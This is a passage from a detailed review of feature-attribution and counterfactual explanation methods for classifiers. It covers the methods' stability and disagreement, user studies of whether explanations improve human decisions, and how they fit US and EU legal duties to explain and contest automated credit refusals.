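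The methods disagreed more about text than about tables. For a classifier that sorts news by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, the methods that weigh single pixels also disagreed strongly, and one pair of rankings had a correlation of only 0.001. But LIME and kernel SHAP, which weigh patches, shared 95% of their top patches, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90, probably because both methods hid the same patches and so ran nearly the same test. This fits the principle in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a disagreement is evidence about the classifier only if both methods use the same baseline and the same kind of altered copies. Otherwise, it may only reflect differences in those choices.

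More recently, Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP and LIME on lending decisions, averaging the sizes of the weights over 100 applicants for SHAP and 50 for LIME. The two methods shared eight of their top ten factors, but the model had only 17 factors, so two random lists of ten would share about six. They shared only one of their top three. LIME's first factor, owning a home outright, was eleventh for SHAP. Differences for a single applicant could be larger or smaller than these averages.

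Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the answers, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or didn't know what to do. Averaging the methods' results doesn't help much. Pratama and Tseng tried it and concluded that the average of two conflicting rankings isn't a consensus, because it depends on how the weights were rescaled. They suggest combining the sets of factors without ranking them.

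*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the classifier so that explanation methods agree about it. A lender could do this only when building a new model, and two methods that agree can still both be wrong.

### What the stabilized versions fix

The simplest way to reduce random noise is to use more copies. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many. If the error of 0.004 came from 5,000 copies, ranking the factors weighted 0.030 and 0.027 correctly in 95% of runs would take about 48,000. A stopping rule automates this by adding copies until the order is clear enough. If two factors have equal weights, the order will never become clear enough, so the rule needs a maximum number of copies and a way to report a tie.

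BayesLIME, a Bayesian version of LIME, gives each weight an interval that probably contains the value LIME would settle on with unlimited copies. In the example, the 95% intervals would run from about 0.022 to 0.038 and from 0.019 to 0.035. They overlap, so the order of the two weights is uncertain. The intervals don't account for the choice of kernel width or bins, which could move both weights well outside them. BayLIME, another Bayesian version, starts from a prior belief about the weights and updates it with the copies. This makes the list more stable, but partly by making it depend less on the classifier.

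DLIME replaces the random copies with a fixed neighborhood, which it takes from clusters in the training data. GLIME and EAGLE, both described earlier, choose copies closer to the case. Chugh and colleagues, who developed EAGLE, compared how well the top five factors matched across runs:

| Method | Remedy | German credit | Census income | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
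| BayesLIME | Intervals, and copies chosen for uncertainty | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| BayLIME | Prior beliefs | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| DLIME | Fixed neighborhood | 0.12 | 0.16 | Not tested |
| GLIME | Closer copies | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| EAGLE | Close and informative copies | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

GLIME was the most stable method on photographs but less stable than ordinary LIME on tabular data, so revised sampling does not guarantee stability. DLIME reuses the same neighborhood, so it should return the same list every time and score 1. It scored lower, so something else must have varied between the runs.

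EAGLE did well everywhere, but the comparison gave each method the same number of queries, not the same amount of time. On re-arrest data, EAGLE took 8.2 seconds for 500 copies and LIME took 0.11. At that rate, LIME could have used about 36,000 copies in the time EAGLE needed, which would have made its random error about 8.5 times smaller. EAGLE makes more sense when each query is slow or expensive, as with a large neural network.

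### A stable list can still be wrong

The lender could make its lists repeatable by fixing the starting point of the random number generator. LIME would then draw the same copies and return the same list, including any mistakes caused by those copies. Patel points out that a method that gave every case the same weights would also be perfectly stable.

Even with unlimited copies, LIME averages the model's behavior over an area that may extend far from the case. Zhang and colleagues tested LIME on artificial data in which a decision tree used three factors to divide the cases into six regions, and a different set of three factors determined the class in each region. In several regions, LIME mostly picked the factors that divided the data, not the ones that mattered locally. Drawing more copies from the usual distance would have made these wrong lists more consistent. When the researchers drew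 the copies from a tenth of that distance in one region, LIME found the right three factors.

This also weakens another of their conclusions. They trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and LIME listed the same five factors, including race and age, across repeated runs. They considered the lists trustworthy, partly because two different defendants got the same factors. But in the artificial data, cases from different regions also got the same factors, and those factors were wrong for some of the cases.

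SHAP's results can also be repeatable but inaccurate. Hwang and colleagues found that replacing the random background cases with a small set of cluster averages made the results more repeatable, but the weights could be far from those SHAP gave with all the training data as background.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared explanations across 27 models that predict wine quality about equally well. LIME gave nearly every test wine the same top factor, whichever model it was explaining. SHAP's top factors differed between models in roughly a tenth of the comparisons. All 27 models may have depended most on the same factor, but LIME would also look this consistent if it were missing differences between them.

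A list that stays the same across runs also does not rule out deception, because a developer can build a model whose LIME and SHAP lists look harmless even though its decisions are harmful.

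## Do people judge decisions better when they see the list?

Besides their simulated tests, Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments with people. For the best known, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs were in snow and none of the huskies were, so it learned to label almost any animal in snow as a wolf. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

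The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten photographs. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

The experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so part of the change may have come from a second look. It also included only a bad classifier, which people were right to trust less, so it can't show whether explanations help people tell good classifiers from bad ones or just make them more suspicious.

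### Finding a flaw in a model

The second experiment did include a better and a worse classifier. The worse one was the classifier described earlier, which told Christian from atheist newsgroup messages partly by words from e-mail headers. The researchers had removed many such misleading words before training the better one. The worse classifier was more accurate on ordinary test messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about religion, which neither had seen (57.3% against 69.0%).

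Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations of how both classifiers had labelled six messages, with up to six words in each explanation. They then chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. A hundred workers saw each combination of explanation method and way of choosing the messages. Most chose correctly with every combination, and they did best with LIME and a varied selection of messages. The experiment compared LIME with the greedy method, which removes one word at a time, but did not compare either method with showing no explanations.

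In the third experiment, crowd workers improved the worse classifier by marking words that it should ignore. Ten people each read ten explanations, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each person, leaving out the words that person had marked. Five new people then worked on each of the ten versions, and five more on each of the resulting 50. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes of work per version, the classifiers did much better on the religious web pages. Workers who saw a varied selection of messages removed about 200 words on average. Again, no group did the task without explanations.

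These are good results for a developer who wants to find out whether a model relies on something irrelevant. They apply less to our loan applicant, who isn't choosing between models and wants to understand one decision. The flaws were also easy to recognize once the explanation showed them, since most people know that snow isn't part of a wolf and that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism.

People do much worse when the flaw looks like an ordinary factor. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), 11 data scientists at a large technology company examined a model that predicts from US census data whether someone has a high income. The researchers had planted several problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Each participant used either SHAP or a readable model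 that adds up a curve for each factor.

Participants noticed only about 2.5 of six issues on average, and only four of the 11 saw anything odd about age. Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One who saw the jump at 38 said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half of them saw scrambled explanations, in which the least important factors appeared as the most important. This made them less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. Across all the groups, about two-thirds rated the model more ready than not. More experienced participants were less easily misled by the scrambled versions.

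The study had no group without tools, so it doesn't show whether the tools helped or hurt. Participants in both the study and the wolf experiment knew about machine learning, so training alone can't explain why the wolf experiment went better. The study suggests that a list helps people when they can see that an entry is absurd, but that they may invent a reason for an entry that is merely surprising.

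### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Testing whether explanations improve individual decisions requires comparing people who see a model's prediction and an explanation with people who see only the prediction. Studies often omit this comparison. In one well-known experiment, five anesthesiologists predicted low blood oxygen better with a model's prediction and a SHAP explanation than with neither. The improvement could have come entirely from the prediction, as Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*.

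Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested this directly by comparing decisions made with and without the list. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed real online purchases that were hard for a retailer's model to classify. They first saw only the details of each purchase, then also the model's score, and finally a list of six factors from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a similar method for models made of decision trees. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and purchases from the same set, reshuffled so that no analyst saw a purchase they had already reviewed. The second study used the real fraud rate of 15%, where the first had used an artificial 50%, and let the analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague. It also added lists of random factors and of irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time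 of purchase.

| What the analysts saw | 2021: accuracy (%) | 2021: seconds per case | 2022: accuracy (%) | 2022: seconds per case | 2022: fraud caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0 | 59.5 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 48.6 |
| Details and score | 51.0 | 44.6 | 82.2 | 51.3 | 49.3 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6 | 50.3 | 83.2 | 57.7 | 38.7 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7 | 45.7 | 81.9 | 67.3 | 38.4 |
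| Details, score and random factors | Not tested | Not tested | 82.7 | 56.3 | 38.7 |
| Details, score and irrelevant factors | Not tested | Not tested | 81.2 | 62.2 | 29.9 |

Neither study established that the lists improve accuracy. In the 2021 study, accuracy was 8 or 9 points higher with LIME and SHAP than with the score alone, but the gains weren't statistically significant. In the 2022 study, the lists made almost no difference. The studies disagree more about the score itself, which lowered accuracy in the first and raised it in the second.

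The fraud rate probably explains much of this. In the first study, the analysts approved roughly three-quarters of the purchases with or without the score, although half were fraudulent. They may have expected the much lower rate they were used to. Accuracy isn't a very good measure in the second study either, since an analyst who approved everything would have been right 85% of the time. The analysts caught less fraud with every kind of list than with the score alone, but these differences weren't significant, and neither were the differences in money lost through wrong decisions.

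In both studies, the analysts decided faster with the score than without it. In the 2022 study, adding SHAP slowed them by 16 seconds per case. Adding LIME slowed them by about 6 seconds, which could be due to chance. SHAP was the first list they saw, so some of the extra time may have gone into getting used to lists.

**Confidence.** In 2022, the analysts were sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score alone, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME. Despite the extra confidence, they didn't pass fewer cases to a senior colleague. With random and irrelevant lists, their confidence was about the same as with the score alone. They could evidently tell a sensible list from a senseless one, though they decided about equally well with either.

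With only three analysts, neither study is strong evidence about people in general. The analysts also saw the explanations last, after a lot of practice. A third experiment from the same company largely avoids both problems. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets, two of them on credit and one on real fraud. Each participant saw cases with and without explanations in random order. The explanations came from eight versions of SHAP with different baselines.

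None of the eight versions significantly changed accuracy, but the estimates aren't precise enough to exclude a modest effect. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the results for the best version would be compatible with accuracy from about 76% to 87%. A typical decision took 11% longer with one version, 16% longer with another, and about the same time with the other six.

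Three versions did raise people's confidence, increasing the odds of a higher rating by about half. For someone who is highly confident in 50% of cases, that would mean about 60%. Confidence was lower when more of the weight was concentrated on a few factors, and people did not find those versions the clearest. These results fit poorly with the idea that a list helps people because it is short.

### Following the system when it is wrong

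Over-reliance means accepting the system's answer when it is wrong. Higher confidence with unchanged accuracy is a warning sign of over-reliance, but doesn't show that it happened. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues infer a risk of over-reliance from the confidence ratings. To measure it directly, researchers have to look separately at the cases the system gets wrong.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites work from 2021 in which explanations led people to accept more incorrect recommendations without improving the combined results of people and system. Kaur and colleagues describe experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which seeing how a model worked could make people more likely to follow its mistakes, probably because they had too much information to take in.

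However, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance and improved decisions. The results may be mixed partly because people can use an explanation to notice a mistake only if the mistake is visible in it. If a fraud model is wrong because it lacks a crucial fact, its list of factors may still look sensible.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

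An explanation might help someone understand a classifier without helping them judge whether it is right. Researchers often test understanding by asking people to predict the classifier's output, and seeing the weights helps more with this than with judging whether the output is right.

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested 335 people online, after excluding 165 who failed a comprehension check. Participants used five factors to predict how a classifier would label wines, people's incomes or types of forest. One group saw only the factors. A second also saw how important each factor was, and a third saw LIME or SHAP weights, which show direction as well as size. After ten practice cases with feedback, everyone predicted the classifier's output for new cases.

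People who could see the weights generally predicted the classifier's output better than those who had never had an explanation. So did people who had practiced with weights but no longer saw them, which suggests they had learned something about the classifier. The size of these effects varied between datasets.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues also asked 20 students to think aloud while doing the task. All those who saw weights added up the bars for each side. They mostly looked at the largest bars and considered the small ones only when the total was close to zero. People who see weights can therefore get the answer by arithmetic, without knowing why any factor counts for or against it.

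This method would fail for our loan applicant. All three bars on the applicant's list point toward refusal, so the list doesn't suggest a close decision, and the credit inquiry isn't there to consider. Even a list of all five effects would look decisive, because they add up to +10.4 points. The decision was close only because the 10% baseline is 10 points below the threshold, which the bars don't show.

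Baer and colleagues tested how much an explanation's correctness matters. They showed 200 people line charts in which a highlighted region marked what a simulated classifier had supposedly used. The highlighting overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice charts, participants predicted the classifier's answer for 20 more.

Participants did worse at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfectly correct highlighting, only some participants predicted much better than chance. Some of those who predicted well still described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier was using. People's own ratings matched their performance only in the group with fully correct explanations, so a lender can't tell whether its explanations work by asking applicants if they found them helpful.

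### Predicting what a change would do

In both experiments, people predicted the output for unchanged cases. The limits described in earlier sections concern what happens when a case changes, and few studies seem to have directly tested whether readers can predict this.

The evidence is thinnest for cases where two factors jointly affect a prediction. *EUCA* (2021), a study of how to explain AI to non-experts, showed participants a colored grid of such a joint effect, such as that of age and body weight on the risk of diabetes. Only a few could read it correctly. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) called for research into how best to convey interactions. A colored grid at least shows the joint effect, which a list of weights leaves out, as with the three two-factor rules discussed earlier. An experiment could test whether readers notice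 this omission or confidently add up the weights.

There is slightly more evidence on whether explanations help people identify changes that would alter a decision. Hase and Bansal (2020) and Arora and colleagues (2022), both cited by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, asked people to work with altered inputs. Neither study found that popular local explanations reliably helped.

Counterfactual explanations ought to do better here. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared them with weights in an experiment where 236 crowd workers estimated the prices of Dutch houses with the help of a model. One group got no explanation and another got SHAP weights. A third saw a single altered version of the house that the model would have priced €50,000 lower. The fourth saw a range of values for each factor instead of a single value.

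| Task | SHAP weights | Single alternative | Range of alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the true price, with the model's estimate and explanation in view | No significant effect | No significant effect | Smaller errors |
| Predict the model's estimate for a new house | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Choose whether to rely on the model, with all details in view | No significant effect | No significant effect | Relied on it more |
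| The same choice, with three of ten details hidden | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |

All the comparisons are with the group that got no explanation. The three kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly from one another, and in the first task the single alternatives had an effect about three-quarters as large as the ranges did, so Röber and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that ranges are clearly superior. No explanation helped with the second task, which is the closest to a test of understanding. Greater reliance on the model was probably good in this experiment, since people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, but it might not be good with a worse model.

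The experiment also concerned prices, which have no threshold to cross, and participants didn't have to say which change would lower the price. So it doesn't settle whether a rejected applicant would learn more from being told "any one of these four changes would have been enough" than from a list of weights.

*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) comes closer to the applicant's situation, since it had 41 people judge counterfactual explanations in realistic credit-application scenarios over two days. The usual computer measures rank the alternative closest to the actual case highest, but people also care how much effort a change would take, which the system's designer may misjudge. The results support estimating effort differently for different people when choosing which alternatives to show. The study measured which explanations people preferred,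 but not whether they understood the decision better.

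## Does a list of main factors satisfy a legal duty to give reasons?

US lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before LIME existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must either give the applicant its specific principal reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. The duty applies whether a loan officer or a scoring model made the decision.

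Under the regulation's section on reasons, a lender can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Telling our applicant "your estimated risk was 20.4% and we decline at 20%" would therefore not be enough, although LIME's list doesn't include this information.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes the official interpretation of these rules. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* explains what counts as a proper statement of reasons:

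- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see what it has to do with credit, such as the age of a car.
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is acceptable, without adding that it was too short.
- No fixed number of reasons is necessary, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

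A notice therefore needs neither the weights nor the signs that a LIME list includes. The accuracy rule is harder to meet. LIME should seldom list a factor that the classifier does not use, but the version of SHAP that fills gaps with plausible values can list one. A lender that reported that factor would be giving a false reason.

Our applicant's score is close enough to the threshold that some lenders would ask a loan officer to review the application. If the officer then refused the loan, the notice would have to include reasons from both the model and the officer's review. A list from LIME could cover only the reasons from the model.

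### Two acceptable lists for one applicant

The interpretation describes two ways to pick reasons from a scoring system. Both select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of a comparison group. That group is either everyone who applied or only the people whose total scores were at or slightly above the minimum needed to pass.

Our lender's score measures risk, so "furthest below average" here means the most extra risk. To apply the first method, suppose that each of the five factors is present in half of all applicants. For the second, count an estimated risk of at least 19% but under 20% as only just passing. Only three of the 32 possible versions of the applicant fall in that range:

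- High debt, short history, high card use and long job tenure: 19.8%
- High debt, short history and a recent inquiry: 19.6%
- High debt and short history only: 19.0%

If these three kinds of people are equally common, the comparisons are as follows, in percentage points of risk:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Difference | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
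| High debt | +6.0 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +6.0 | 0.0 |
| Short history | +3.0 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +3.0 | 0.0 |
| High card use | +2.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.7 | +1.3 |
| Recent inquiry | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Long job tenure | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

When the applicant is compared with all applicants, the reasons are debt, history, card use and the inquiry, in that order, so a lender that gives only three would leave out the inquiry. Against people who barely passed, the only reasons are card use and the inquiry, because everyone in that group shares the other two. If that group began at 18% instead of 19%, history would also be a reason, but debt still would not.

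Both methods are acceptable, yet the first puts high debt at the top of its list and the second omits it. The second is better at finding what separated this applicant from an approval, but it is less useful to someone who plans to apply to a stricter lender. Its list can also change when the lender moves the threshold.

The lender could get the same differences from SHAP by using each comparison group as the background cases, because this classifier adds up its factors. LIME's weights of 6.0, 3.0, 2.0 and 0.6 put the factors in the same order as the comparison with all applicants. The interpretation also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either official method. But both official methods rely on each factor having its own score. Factors don't have their own scores in a random forest or a neural network with interactions, so the lender would first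 have to choose how to divide up the total. There would then be no single official list to compare with LIME's.

When a lender uses a credit score in its decision, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. The extra place is for the kind of factor that our applicant's three-item list left out. But these factors explain the credit score, and the CFPB says that disclosing them doesn't satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal. The lender can also name the inquiry in its statement of those reasons, since the regulation's sample denial form lists the number of recent inquiries as a reason.

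A list of weights, reduced to the names of the factors, fits the US duty quite well if it is accurate and uses a suitable comparison group. A counterfactual explanation fits it less reliably. The nearest alternative for our applicant, a debt ratio just under 58%, involves only debt, so a notice based on it could leave out other principal reasons. The four counterfactual sets at the 20% threshold would produce an acceptable notice naming four factors, but the lender wouldn't have to add that changing any one of them would have been enough, which is probably what the applicant would most like to know.

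Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, criticize both kinds of explanation because each highlights a few factors and withholds the rest. The lender chooses which factors to show, which gives it unchecked power. The lender also needs a common scale to compare a change in debt with a change in job tenure, and the spread of values in the training data doesn't show which change is easier for a particular person. A factor also may not correspond to something a person can do. Someone might lengthen their job tenure by turning down a better job, for instance, and lose income. Such advice can also go out of date if the lender retrains its model. The loan example supports the first criticism, since a lender could choose between two very different lists without breaking the rules.

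### The status of US guidance on complex models

The CFPB once told lenders, in a 2022 circular, that they couldn't use an algorithm too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons. It added that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to check the approximation's accuracy. In a second circular, in 2023, it said that lenders shouldn't pick a reason from the sample form if it didn't reflect the real one.

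The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The bureau said at the time that the withdrawals weren't necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Financial Protection Act* notes that the bureau didn't question what the documents said. Regulation B and its official interpretation remain in place, so a lender that uses a complex model must still give accurate reasons, but the bureau's explicit warning about methods like LIME is no longer in effect.

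The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners on November 4, 2026. The announcement, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), uses the US government's new name for AI in general. The framework, OCC (2026), covers credit decisions, but according to a footnote it applies more to generative AI and autonomous agents. Other models come under the principles in an earlier bulletin on model risk management, so an ordinary credit classifier would fall mainly under that bulletin.

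According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC framework doesn't create new requirements for banks or change their legal duties. The framework warns that a system's opacity can make an outcome harder to explain. For our lender, Regulation B remains the main source of the duty to give reasons.

### What EU law asks for

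The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer couldn't be relied on to pay.

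The Court held that the company had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the customer's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, because the customer couldn't understand it. The Court suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

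This suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation more closely than a list of weights. A list with weights and a baseline could still help to explain the principles, so providing both would be safest. However, the word "result" could mean either the credit assessment that Dun & Bradstreet produced or the phone operator's decision about the contract. A scoring company might be able to say how different data would have changed the score without knowing its client's threshold. A customer who learned only that would still not know what had determined the client's decision.

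The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only when a machine decides without real human involvement. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, which also concerned credit scoring, the Court interpreted "decision" broadly, so producing a score can itself count as a decision if another company relies on it heavily.

The EU's new consumer credit directive has a more specific duty, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026. If a lender assesses someone's creditworthiness with automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

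Weights help to explain the assessment, and a counterfactual explanation covers the effect on the decision. The statement suggested earlier combines both and comes closest to the directive's wording. It would still need to explain the risks plainly, such as the chance that the model is wrong about people with unusual records.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on systems the Act lists as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organization that used the system for an explanation. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision". The Act doesn't define "main elements". A list of the largest weights is a natural reading, but when an applicant is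 refused by 0.4 points, the threshold and the inquiry seem equally part of the decision. Giving both kinds of explanation would therefore fit the requirement better than giving either alone. Neither describes the system's role, such as whether a loan officer could have overruled it.

The date from which people can use this right is uncertain. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it appears to have kept its original date. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can use Article 86 until December 2027. The question matters less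 for credit than for hiring or education, because Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and borrowers can rely on the consumer credit directive.

### Can an explanation show that the decision was wrong?

One purpose of these duties is to let people challenge decisions. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes how an explanation might help by letting someone notice a conflict with their own sense of what should matter. For example, if LIME shows that asking for a larger loan raised an applicant's chance of approval, the applicant may suspect that the model is faulty.

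Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that such a conflict is weak evidence about the applicant's own case. They judge a decision by the lender's own standard. A refusal is wrong if the applicant's true chance of repaying, given the correct facts, is high enough for the lender to approve the loan. They then pair three kinds of explanation with expectations that people commonly have:

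- **Counterfactuals:** very similar people should get the same decision.
- **LIME:** a factor that makes repayment more likely, such as income, should never count against someone.
- **Anchors:** certain facts should be enough to justify a particular decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if an explanation conflicts with one of these expectations, even a correct one, the model can be wrong somewhere near the case without being wrong about the case itself.

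In one of their counterexamples, each applicant has a single factor between 0 and 1, which equals their true chance of repaying. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 50%. Its model wrongly estimates the chance as twice the factor for values up to 0.5, then lowers the estimate to zero as the factor rises to 1. An applicant with a value of 0.2 gets an estimate of 40%, so the lender refuses. A very similar applicant with 0.26 gets 52%, so the lender approves.

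The two applicants' true chances of repaying are 20% and 26%, so the lender should have refused both. The first applicant can fairly complain that the lender should have treated them alike, but the mistake exposed by the counterfactual was approving the second applicant.

The counterexample for LIME is less convincing as an argument about refusals. It uses the same model and an applicant with a value of 0.6, whom the lender correctly approves. LIME gives the factor a negative weight, although a higher value should help. But in the range where the model's score falls as the value rises, it refuses only applicants at 0.75 and above, and all of them deserved a loan. For them, the negative weight would accompany a wrong refusal. It's easy to construct other models where it wouldn't, so such a weight still doesn't prove that a refusal was wrong, but the proof doesn't show how often such weights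 accompany wrong refusals in practice.

For LIME, the theorem also requires all the altered copies to be close to the case and the surrogate to fit them well. LIME's default method for tabular data doesn't keep all the copies close, so a weight with an unexpected sign may reflect an error far from the case, or no error at all.

Leonelli (2026) also objects, in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, that someone who challenges a LIME explanation is challenging an approximation, not the model. Leonelli goes too far in claiming that LIME's explanations have no formal relationship to the model, since Garreau and von Luxburg derived formulas for that relationship. But an applicant who proves that a weight is absurd may have proved only that the surrogate fits the model badly. Counterfactual sets avoid this problem because the search checks each counterfactual against the classifier itself.

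This is consistent with Selbst and Barocas, who also thought intuition was an inadequate test and wanted developers to explain how and why they built a model as they did. An odd weight can be a good reason to investigate, as the weight on snow was in the wolf experiment. Freiesleben and colleagues agree that errors nearby can be a starting point for a challenge, but they argue that an applicant needs stronger evidence to have a decision reversed, and they propose three kinds.

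A lender's choice among equally good models depends partly on arbitrary settings, such as the starting point of a random number generator. Suppose the lender repeats the training 100 times with different settings, and 60 of the models refuse the applicant while 40 approve. Whichever answer is right, at least 40% of the models are wrong. Unless the lender has a good reason to prefer the model it used, the applicant can say there was at least a 40% chance of a wrong answer. Our applicant's 0.4-point margin makes such a split quite likely. This test can't detect a mistake that all the models share.

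If the credit inquiry on our applicant's record belongs to someone else with the same name, the corrected estimate is 19.8% and the lender should approve the loan. To find such errors, people need to see the data the lender used and try corrected values in the model. Explanations are more useful here than the paper's title suggests. The three-item LIME list gives the applicant no reason to check the inquiry, but the counterfactual sets show that an error in any of four facts would be decisive.

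The model may ignore some facts, for example that the applicant has a signed contract to sell a house and will pay off the debt next month. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the lender should consider such evidence, and offer a proof that perfect estimates based on more facts can't lead to more wrong decisions on average. The proof works only if the lender's threshold is 50%. Suppose everyone appears to have a 15% risk of default, and new evidence divides them equally into people with risks of 5% and 25%. With our lender's 20% threshold, the share of wrong decisions rises from 15% to 40%, because the lender now refuses many people who would have repaid. The argument holds if we measure the cost of mistakes instead of their number. A 20% threshold makes sense for a lender that loses four times as much from a default as from turning away a good customer, and the extra evidence lowers that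 lender's total cost by about a fifth.

The paper argues that the GDPR may already give people rights to all three kinds of evidence. The regulation lets them express their point of view and contest a fully automated decision, and under its preamble, organizations should correct inaccurate data and reduce errors. The Court's suggestion in C-203/22 also supports letting people find out how different data would have affected the decision. The claim about disagreement among models is weaker, because it would require the lender to train models it doesn't otherwise need. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge this burden, as well as the risk of exposing a company's proprietary information, but reply that a right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who can't get the evidence to do it.
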